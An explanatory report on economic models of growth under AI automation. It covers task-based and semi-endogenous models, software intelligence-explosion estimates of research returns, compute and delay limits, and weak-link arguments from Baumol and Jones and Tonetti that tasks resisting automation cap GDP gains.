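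Physical laws may also cap P, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. The example therefore shows that an intelligence explosion could cause an output explosion, but only with further assumptions about how much thinking can improve physical work.

### Hanson's model: fast growth without infinity

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tried to estimate conservatively how much machine intelligence would speed up growth. To avoid an explosion, he assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together and technology that improves at a fixed rate regardless of the economy's size. He had announced a first version of the paper in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998).

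Output depends on labour L, ordinary capital K and computers M:

Y = A·L^h·K^k·M^c, with h + k + c below one

Ordinary computers make workers more productive, but intelligent machines can also replace them. They are too expensive at first, and once their price has fallen far enough, firms build as many as they need. In the long run, growth is

growth = (a + h·n + c·p)/(1 − k − c)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. When machines replace workers, labour's exponent h drops to zero and is added to the exponent on computers, c.

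Hanson set h at 0.25, k at 0.5 and c at 0.02. In his model, technology grows by 1 percent a year, population by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years. Before machine intelligence, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles in 18 months. If people prefer human service in some jobs, and those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles in 27 months.

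Nearly all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling after machines had replaced workers, the same formula would give growth of only 4.3 percent. The 45 percent forecast makes a conservative assumption about returns to scale but not about computer prices, which must keep halving every two years while computers do most of the economy's work.

In a second version, technology improves with experience. General technology improves as the economy's cumulative output grows, and computer prices fall as people use computers more. Hanson chose the strength of these effects to match a doubling time of 16 years before machine intelligence. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, no steady growth rate exists and growth accelerates continually. If people invest fixed shares of output, the feedback makes output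 infinite at a finite date.

A change of one percentage point in labour's exponent thus turns ordinary growth into explosive growth. Hanson was right to treat this version as an illustration, since nobody could measure the parameters precisely enough to know which kind of growth applies to the economy.

Hanson also let machines take over jobs gradually. Suppose jobs are ranked by humans' advantage over computers, and that this advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. This pace therefore assumes that growth is already very fast.

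Hanson defended such growth as plausible by citing his own projection from past growth modes. Its median estimate was that the world economy would shift to doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek compare these mechanisms in a single framework. They find that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost all standard assumptions, while automating research alone may or may not.

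Natural resources weaken the effect of automating production but don't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose land and other fixed resources receive 5 percent of income, and capital receives the rest because machines do all the work. Capital's share, α in Zeira's formula, is then 0.95, so long-run growth is 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times when the share is one third. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth rises from 1.5 to 20 percent a year. Because land is fixed, output grows exponentially instead of doubly exponentially.

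The economy approaches that long-run rate slowly. If machines initially produce a third of their value each year, with the same saving and depreciation as before, output growth begins at about 4 percent and takes roughly 80 years to reach 10 percent. A very high long-run growth rate therefore doesn't imply short GDP doubling times soon after automation.

Automating research alone has a smaller permanent effect if ideas get harder to find as quickly as the economy-wide estimates suggest. With human researchers, technology grows at λn/(1−φ), where n is population growth. If machines do the research and the number of machines grows with output, the formula becomes

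growth of technology = λn/(1−φ−λ)

Trammell and Korinek take λ/(1−φ) to be about one third, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues. Technology growth then rises from a third of population growth to half of it. With a constant population, technology growth eventually fades to zero, though it could surge first as society moves large amounts of computing power into research.

If λ is greater than 1−φ for automated research, growth becomes hyperbolic even though people still do the production work. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this could happen because machines can work as one large, closely connected system, while human researchers communicate slowly. But adding researchers might only bring technological progress closer to a maximum rate, for example if experiments have to follow one another. Firms may also invest less in innovation if competitors soon make each invention obsolete.

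When machines do both production and research, hyperbolic growth needs much weaker assumptions. With Y = A·K, capital grows exponentially even if technology stands still, provided that machines produce enough to replace themselves. The number of machines doing research therefore also grows exponentially, so technology keeps improving, which raises the growth rate of capital. This loop produces a finite-time singularity no matter how steeply ideas get harder to find, as long as φ is finite and capital contributes to research. This is consistent with the earlier condition, in which 1/(1−α) becomes infinite as α approaches one.

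Even then, ideas that are hard to find can delay the explosion for a long time. Suppose A starts at one third and grows by 1 percent a year at first, 1−φ is 3, and research effort is proportional to the number of machines. With a saving rate of 25 percent and a depreciation rate of 5 percent, solving the equations numerically gives output growth of about 4 percent a year at the start, 11 percent after 40 years and 30 percent after 63. Output becomes infinite after about 78 years. If A kept growing by 1 percent a year, output growth would take about 141 years to reach 30 percent and output would never become infinite.

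A 5 percent share for land doesn't prevent hyperbolic growth in the fully automated economy if capital plays more than a negligible part in research. If natural resources are instead essential and hard to replace, output eventually depends on how quickly research finds ways to use them more efficiently. Growth could then accelerate for a long time before slowing down, even with every job automated.

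### Data as the source of feedback

In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), output becomes infinite in finite time without a separate research sector. Doing a task generates data, which AI systems use to learn to do it better. As data accumulate, capital becomes more productive at tasks already automated, and firms find it worthwhile to automate more tasks. Each additional unit of data helps less than the one before, but data do not wear out.

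With a fixed amount of capital, automation may start fast but eventually becomes slow. If the economy approaches full automation, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. A share that halves between years 10 and 20, for example, doesn't halve again until year 40. People keep some tasks for a long time because machines are less efficient at them and firms can use their limited capital better elsewhere. Output growth also falls toward zero in the long run.

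Farboodi and colleagues prove that once people can invest in more capital, output and consumption can become infinite in finite time, on a path that is optimal for households. Data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but more capital produces more output and therefore more data, which makes capital more productive.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose machines do all tasks, so Y = A·K, and their productivity depends on the data stock D:

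A = D^η

where η is between zero and one because data have diminishing returns. Each unit of output adds a unit of data, so dD/dt = Y. If people save a share s and machines do not wear out, then dK/dt = s·Y. Capital and data grow from the same output, so K eventually approaches s·D. Substituting gives

dD/dt = s·D^(1+η)

This is hyperbolic for any positive η, even though each additional unit of data is less useful than the last. Stronger diminishing returns do delay the date when output becomes infinite. In terms of output, the exponent B is η/(1+η), so starting from 3 percent growth, the date is about 100 years away if η is 0.5 and about 367 years away if η is 0.1.

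Unlike most models of explosive growth, this one doesn't require tasks to be good substitutes for one another. Capital and labour may complement each other today, but with enough data and capital, machines take over nearly every task.

The proof assumes that enough data can make machines productive without limit at every task. This is a strong assumption, because physical limits or a need for human involvement might prevent it for some tasks. The version with investment also treats all tasks as alike, which Farboodi and colleagues describe as a simplification that doesn't affect the explosion. The model is good evidence that diminishing returns to data do not rule out an explosion, but it doesn't show that data can automate every task.

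### What each model predicts

Most of these models measure output as a quantity of one all-purpose good, whereas real GDP combines many goods. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that full automation could raise or lower measured growth once new goods appear. So even if the quantity of the model's single good became infinite, measured GDP might not.

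The table lists each model's growth path if its assumptions hold forever.

| Model | Main assumption | Growth path | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeira's task model | Machines do a fixed share α of tasks, and technology grows at rate g | Exponential, at g/(1−α) per worker | No |
| Y = A·K, constant A | Machines do all production, and their productivity is constant | Exponential, at s·A − δ | No |
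| Aghion and colleagues, automated goods | Machines do all production, and their productivity rises steadily | Doubly exponential (Type I) | No |
| Aghion and colleagues, automated ideas | Machines do all research | Hyperbolic if σ/(1−α) > 1−φ (Type II) | Yes, if the condition holds |
| Aghion and colleagues, incomplete automation | Machines do part of production and part of research, with an elasticity of substitution of one | Hyperbolic if γ > 1 (Type II) | Yes, if the condition holds |
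| Aghion and colleagues, superintelligence | AI improves itself, with ω above zero | Hyperbolic for intelligence | Yes for intelligence; for output only if physical tasks are inessential or their productivity also explodes |
| Hanson, fixed technology trends | Machines replace workers, and computer prices keep halving every two years | Exponential, at 45 percent a year | No |
| Hanson, learning by doing | Technology improves with experience | Exponential, or continually accelerating if the feedback is strong enough | Yes in the accelerating case, with fixed investment shares |
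| Trammell and Korinek, production only | Machines do all production, fixed resources receive 5 percent of income, and technology grows at a fixed rate | Exponential, at 20 times the growth rate of technology | No |
| Trammell and Korinek, research only | Machines do all research, and people remain essential in production | Hyperbolic if λ > 1−φ, otherwise slower | Only if λ > 1−φ |
| Trammell and Korinek, both | Machines do all production and research, and no essential resource limits output | Hyperbolic | Yes |
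| Farboodi and colleagues, fixed capital | Data improve machines, but people cannot add capital | Growth fades | No |
| Farboodi and colleagues, growing capital | Data improve machines at every task, and people invest in more of them | Hyperbolic | Yes |

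## Does automating research make an explosion more likely?

Automating research makes an explosion more likely because research improves the machines that do the research. The feedback could start with AI software, since a company can use a better AI system to develop the next one almost immediately, while better chips need new factories. Current estimates suggest that fully automated software research would more likely than not speed itself up. But the estimates are rough, a shortage of computing power could stop the process, and GDP growth might not accelerate even if software research does.

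### The software loop and its threshold

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much research a given stock of computers can do. It grows according to the idea production function:

dA/dt = R^λ·A^φ

R is research effort, λ measures the returns to adding researchers, and 1−φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Human research effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Under full automation, the researchers are AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers, so software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them. R then equals k·A, where k is a constant, and the growth rate of A becomes

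(dA/dt)/A = k^λ·A^(λ−(1−φ))

This growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than 1−φ. Economists usually write the condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/(1−φ)

If r is above one, the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential. If r is below one, the growth rate falls.

Above the threshold, this is the hyperbolic equation with B = λ − (1−φ), so software quality becomes infinite after a time of 1/(B·g0), where g0 is the initial growth rate.

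Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a case where λ is 1.40 and 1−φ is 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and B is 0.39. They take the current pace from estimates that better software halves the computing power needed to train a given AI system about every 4.5 months, or continuous growth of 15.4 percent a month. At that starting pace, the model reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.7 months. Progress is ten times as fast as today after 15 months, when a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues put the tenfold speed-up at about 17 months because they let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months.

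If r is instead 0.7, with the same starting pace and the same value of 1−φ, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before. Software still improves 100-fold, but this takes more than five years, and by then the growth rate has fallen to a quarter of its starting level.

| r | Time to improve 100-fold (months) | Growth rate at that point, relative to the start | Infinite after (months) |
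|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 65 | 0.25 | Never |
| 1.0 | 30 | 1 | Never |
| 1.2 | 19 | 2.5 | 32 |
| 1.39 | 14 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 1.9 | 7 | 66 | 7.1 |

The table assumes that automated research starts at today's pace, but it could start much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. With r at 0.7, a thousandfold jump in research effort would make progress about 130 times as fast at first. Progress would take 21 months to slow to today's pace, and software would by then have improved ten-million-fold. This arithmetic greatly overstates what would happen, because it ignores every limit except diminishing returns. It does show that a very large burst is possible when r is below one, even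 though lasting acceleration is not.

### How large is r for software?

Under steady growth, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. If software quality grows by 60 percent a year and the number of researchers by 40 percent, r is 1.5.

By this measure, r is about one third for the US economy and about five for computer chips, based on the Moore's law figures given earlier. Chip progress never exploded despite its high r, because a high r produces acceleration only when the technology does the research that improves it, and better chips did not turn into more chip researchers.

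AI may not have to do all of the research. If AI does a share f of the research tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, the condition becomes f·r > 1. With r at 1.39, AI would have to do at least 72 percent of the tasks. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably getting closer, citing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists. They also say Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. That percentage measures something different from f, but it is consistent with their conclusion.

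The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90 percent credible intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above the threshold.

The worked case is based on an average λ estimate of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In the standard theory, λ is at most one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If the true λ were one and 1−φ stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99, just under the threshold.

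The figure may be high because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers. Some software advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only on large computers. Attributing all the progress to researchers will then give an estimate that is too high for a world with a fixed stock of computers.

Other errors could push r up or down:

- Most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training. They leave out later training and better tools for using a model, so true r may be higher.
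- The estimates assume that a more capable system is worth proportionally more researchers. A brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could, which would also raise r.
- Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by counting the authors of published papers. If they drew a field's boundary in the wrong place, the error could go either way.
- The estimates measure how efficiently companies train AI systems, but the size of the automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they run them. Nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for the two.

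The estimates support the view in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This support is not fully independent, because Tom Davidson co-wrote both that paper and the one by Chan and colleagues. The evidence makes r above one a reasonable best guess, but it is a weak basis for choosing between 1.1 and 1.9. An r of 1.1 would put infinity more than five years away, while 1.9 would put it about seven months away.

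### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

Researchers test ideas for better AI by running experiments, which use computing power. A larger automated workforce produces more ideas without increasing the computing power available to test them.

How much this matters depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose it needs 1 percent of the computing power of a company's largest training run, and the company has as much computing power for experiments as one such run uses. The company can then run 100 experiments, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. More efficient software doesn't help by itself, because it also makes the largest training runs more effective, and a useful experiment still needs 1 percent of their computing power.

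Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found from limited data that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. They might also find improvements that need few experiments or none. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that settling the question requires more data, much of which only AI companies have.

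Time also constrains research, because some steps have to follow others and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds to the two parameters in r a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. With such a limit, historical growth rates are no longer enough to predict whether the loop will explode, because they come from a period when human researchers were few, before millions of machines could work on the same problems.

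### When research in one field helps another

AI can also do research in fields other than software. In the innovation-network model of Davidson and colleagues, research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Each sector has diminishing returns, as in other semi-endogenous models, but two feedback loops work against them. In the technological loop, for example, better software helps researchers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning superexponential, if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns.

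A stripped-down version with two research sectors shows how the loops add up. Let the AI workforce W be the product of software quality, chip performance per dollar, and spending on chips. AI does all software research and a share f of chip research. When W grows by 1 percent, output grows by e percent, and spending on chips grows in proportion to output. If growth is steady, software quality grows r_S times as fast as W, chip performance f·r_H times as fast, and spending e times as fast, where r_S and r_H are the returns to research in software and chips. The growth of W is the sum of the three, so

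growth of W = (r_S + f·r_H + e) × growth of W

Steady growth is possible only if the bracket equals one. If it is larger, growth accelerates.

Suppose r_S is 0.7, so software research by itself would slow down. Let r_H be 5, as the Moore's law figures suggest, and let f be 5 percent and e be 0.1. The bracket is then 0.70 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.05, and growth accelerates. Automating 5 percent of chip research makes a large difference because chip research has had high returns. If r_H were one third, the figure for the whole economy, the same automation would add less than 0.02 and the bracket would be about 0.82.

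Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation of their own, much richer model. Its main inputs are:

- full automation of software research,
- 5 percent automation in the other sectors,
- rates of improvement calibrated to trends in AI progress.

The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues also examined bottlenecks, tasks that hold back the rest because people still have to do them. Bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

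The six-year figure assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when that automation will happen. The result is also sensitive to the exponents. In the two-sector example, lowering r_S from 0.70 to 0.64 brings the bracket down to 0.99 and ends the acceleration, and no estimate of r is nearly that precise. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much these bottlenecks would slow progress. The model is good evidence that studying software alone understates the chance of an explosion, but much weaker evidence about when one would happen.

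### When do the hyperbolic models stop applying?

The hyperbolic equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A company trains a system, puts it to work on research, and uses the results to build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that keeps computing speeds doubling, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

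Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. The size of each gain hardly matters. If the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, there is no singularity however much each generation achieves, because the total time is infinite. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 as long, the total time is finite, and capability becomes infinite even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it. However, the total is about 100 times the length of the first generation, so if the first took three months, the singularity would be about 25 years away.

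Generation times are unlikely to shrink to zero. Companies can improve the software tools around a model within seconds, but training a model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, and each improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles at a fast exponential rate. Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have four phases:

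1. Exponential growth at the pace of human research.
2. Accelerating growth, as automation shortens the rounds.
3. Exponential growth at the pace of machine research.
4. A slowdown as AI approaches a ceiling, which might come from limited training data, the limits of silicon chips, or the limits of neural networks.

A hyperbola could describe the second phase well and fail in the third.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. With any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, their version of the software equation never reaches infinity, whatever the value of r. When r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so growth is still doubly exponential.

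The delay greatly slows the acceleration in the early years. If software has been doubling every 4.5 months, solving the delayed equation numerically shows that after 18 months it is about 80 times better and improving roughly two and a half times as fast as at the start. Without the delay, it would already have become infinite. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about three years with the delay, compared with 15 months without it.

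Such growth would still be extraordinary. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### How uncertain is the date?

Li and colleagues also replaced the smooth curve with improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and better software makes the next one likely to arrive sooner. The model still explodes with certainty if r is above one and never does if r is one or less. But it now gives a range of possible explosion dates instead of a single date, and that range depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones.

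They also asked how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. The observer in their test records the waiting time before each improvement and, after a fixed number of them, decides which kind of growth is under way, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, which is B·ln(1 + h) for improvements of size h. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is about

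3.19/ℓ^(2/3)

The table uses Chan and colleagues' central values. Times are in months from the start.

| Effect of each improvement | Mean date of infinity | 5th to 95th percentile | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Mean time of detection | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 percent | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Adds 10 percent | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
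| Doubles quality | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Multiplies quality by ten | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in small steps, the observer can detect acceleration with more than half the expected time still to go. If each step doubles quality, the observer detects it only after progress has become ten times as fast.

Real observers would do worse than the one in the test, who knows the original rate of progress and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as it happens. Outsiders see only published papers, product releases and whatever companies choose to report.

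Not knowing r adds far more uncertainty than random timing does. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a probability distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74 percent chance that r is above one. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 percent chance that it exceeds ten. The mean wait is infinite because values of r barely above one produce extremely long waits. These figures illustrate the mathematics, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that they are not forecasts.

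The date of the explosion also depends on how companies use their automated workers. Permanently assigning half of them to other work, such as safety research, would lengthen the wait from 16.7 to 44 months (a factor of 2^1.4) but would not prevent the explosion. To prevent it, companies would have to keep raising the share assigned to other work, to 47 percent when software is ten times better than today and 85 percent when it is a thousand times better.

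### Why an AI explosion need not be a GDP explosion

In the software models, the quantity that becomes infinite is usually AI efficiency, and GDP does not appear in the equations. Ord describes these as models of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, since they multiply the number of AI workers without making each one more intelligent. Even with unlimited computing power, AI might remain weak at work whose answers are hard to check. Much recent progress has come from training on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers.

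Some measures of capability can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, if an AI system's average working time between mistakes goes to infinity, that means only that the system has become fully reliable at the tasks in the test.

Better AI also raises output only to the extent that production uses it. Suppose output depends on AI services with an exponent of 0.02, the value Hanson gave to computers before machine intelligence. With everything else fixed, a 100-fold improvement in AI then raises output by about 10 percent. With an exponent of 0.5, the same improvement raises output tenfold. In both cases, output rises once, without a lasting increase in its growth rate. The gains are smaller if other tasks are essential and hard to replace, as in Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links.

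The software loop can also run faster than the rest of the economy can respond. In the worked case it takes less than a year and a half, because it needs no new buildings, chips or power stations. Chan and colleagues note that manufacturing and construction cycles take years, and that even AI systems far better than any human might not greatly accelerate technology in general. Scientific experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulation. In biology, AI may have to learn from slow and expensive laboratory work, whereas in software research it can often test a change immediately.

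For GDP to explode as well, better AI has to speed up research and production outside software, and the extra output has to be reinvested in both. The model of Davidson and colleagues includes these links, so output can become infinite along with AI research. The strength of the links will differ from field to field. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how much AI can accelerate a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how tightly the remaining tasks limit progress. A software explosion would sharply raise AI's productivity at the tasks it already performs. It would raise the share of tasks AI performs only where greater efficiency also brought new abilities, and many of the limits set by the other tasks would remain.

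## How much do tasks that resist automation slow growth?

Tasks that resist automation could keep growth near its present rate for decades, even if machines do nearly everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated this effect with US data. If AI continues the automation patterns of the past 70 years, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Both results depend on how easily one task can substitute for another and how fast machines take over the work that people still do, and neither is well known.

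### Baumol's cost disease

A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform today as it did 200 years ago, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, because otherwise few people would choose music. Concerts therefore become steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

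Baumol's cost disease slows growth when people keep buying services whose productivity grows slowly, even as their relative price rises. Suppose spending is initially split equally between goods, whose productivity grows by 4 percent a year, and services, whose productivity never changes. The economy at first grows by 2 percent a year. Goods become 4 percent cheaper relative to services each year, but if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the quantity of goods people buy relative to services rises by only 2 percent. The share of spending that goes to goods therefore falls. After 35 years, it is a third, and the economy grows by 1.3 percent a year. After a century, it is 12 percent, and growth is down to 0.5 percent a year, although productivity in goods has risen 55-fold.

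Jones (2025) applies Baumol's cost disease to AI, arguing that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Automation counteracts the cost disease by moving tasks from the group with slow productivity growth to the group with fast productivity growth. Whether overall growth rises or falls depends on whether automation or the cost disease has the stronger effect.

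### Production with weak links

Michael Kremer gave the idea its best-known form in another 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. O-rings are the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The flight would have failed even if every other part had worked perfectly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares an economy to a car that has some parts that could handle 300 miles an hour, but whose top speed is limited by the rest.

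Economists write this as a production function that combines the outputs of n tasks:

Y = (Y1^ρ + Y2^ρ + ... + Yn^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not the effect of ideas on output as in the automation models. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task with very large output adds almost nothing to the sum. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task, the weak link.

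The elasticity σ describes whether more of one task can make up for less of another, such as whether a hospital with better record-keeping can manage with fewer nurses. It can be low even when machines are good substitutes for workers within each task. Jones and Tonetti let machines replace people completely within a single task, and *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) also distinguishes substitution between tasks from substitution within them.

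### What infinite productivity would add

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some group of tasks and nothing else changes. To find the gain, divide the tasks into that group and the rest:

Y^ρ = a1·Y1^ρ + a0·Y0^ρ

Y1 is the output of the first group, Y0 is the output of the rest, and a1 and a0 measure their importance. In a competitive economy, the first group's share of total spending is s = a1·(Y1/Y)^ρ, so the second term equals (1 − s)·Y^ρ. As Y1 goes to infinity, the first term vanishes because ρ is negative. What remains is

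Ynew^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

Ynew/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labour's share pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. For cognitive work, s is therefore about one third.

| σ | Power σ/(1 − σ) | GDP gain from infinite software (s = 2 percent) | GDP gain from infinite cognitive work (s = one third) |
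|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 percent | 11 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6.2 percent | 238 percent |
| 0.9 | 9 | 20 percent | about 3,700 percent |
| 1 | – | Infinite | Infinite |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive labour makes the economy only 19 percent larger (they report 18). If this one-time gain were spread over ten years, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation by Jones in which the automated work makes up half of the economy and GDP also rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

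The gains stay modest even when few weak links remain. If an economy has 20 equally important tasks and σ is 0.3, making 17 of them infinitely productive multiplies output by about 2.3.

The formula is severe partly because it leaves everyone else where they were. Displaced workers would look for other jobs, and the remaining tasks would then get more hands. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this in a model of AI research, where people can concentrate on whatever machines can't yet do. With unlimited computing power, the most that automating a share α of research tasks can do is multiply research capacity by

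(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

The power is larger by one. With σ at 0.3, automating half the tasks multiplies research capacity by at most 2.7, automating 90 percent by at most 27, and automating 99 percent by at most about 720, so automating the last few tasks adds far more to capacity than automating the first half. Moving workers to the remaining tasks would also raise the GDP gains in the table, but by less, because those tasks also need buildings and equipment, which don't move with office workers.

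Weak links also make losses larger than gains. With σ at 0.3, halving the output of software would cut GDP by about 3.3 percent, while making it infinite would add only 0.9 percent. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that, for this reason, the harm from AI could arrive before the benefits, for example if someone used it to hack the financial system.

### How much past growth came from automation?

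Jones and Tonetti looked for the effect of weak links in US data. In their accounting, a firm does each task with either people or machines and switches to machines once they are cheaper. At the moment of switching, the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Growth in TFP is then

TFP growth = z + l + sK·(k − l)

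where k is how fast machines improve at their tasks, l is how fast people improve at theirs, z covers all other sources of productivity, and sK is capital's share of income.

Official statistics give TFP growth and capital's share but not k or l. To separate them, Jones and Tonetti needed the automation rate x, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, after considering research assistants, to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks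 each year.

Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises their measured productivity by x/(1 − σ) a year, or about 2.4 percent when σ is 0.3 and x is 1.7 percent. Labour's productivity term grew by 2.3 percent a year, which leaves about −0.1 percent for z and l together, so people hardly got better at the tasks they kept. The statistics already remove the effect of more schooling, and Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, would write essays or invert matrices much better than a graduate in 1950. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

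This minimum holds only if the tasks that firms automate have, on average, higher labour costs than those they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easier for machines than tasks people find easy, such as walking.

They then asked what would have happened if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become ever cheaper and, because σ is low, would have taken a shrinking share of spending. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would have added less and less to growth, and private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

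| Sector | Automation stops in | Automation rate (percent a year) | Machines' lead over people (points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost (percent, at least) | Range for σ from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87 | 57–134 |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28 | 22–39 |
| Computers | 1987 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20 | 14–30 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57 | 48–74 |
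| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50 | 37–73 |
| Software | 1987 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50 | 25–95 |

A loss of more than 100 percent means productivity would have fallen. Private business loses more than most of its parts do, mainly because automation stops 37 years earlier, so the losses have longer to build up.

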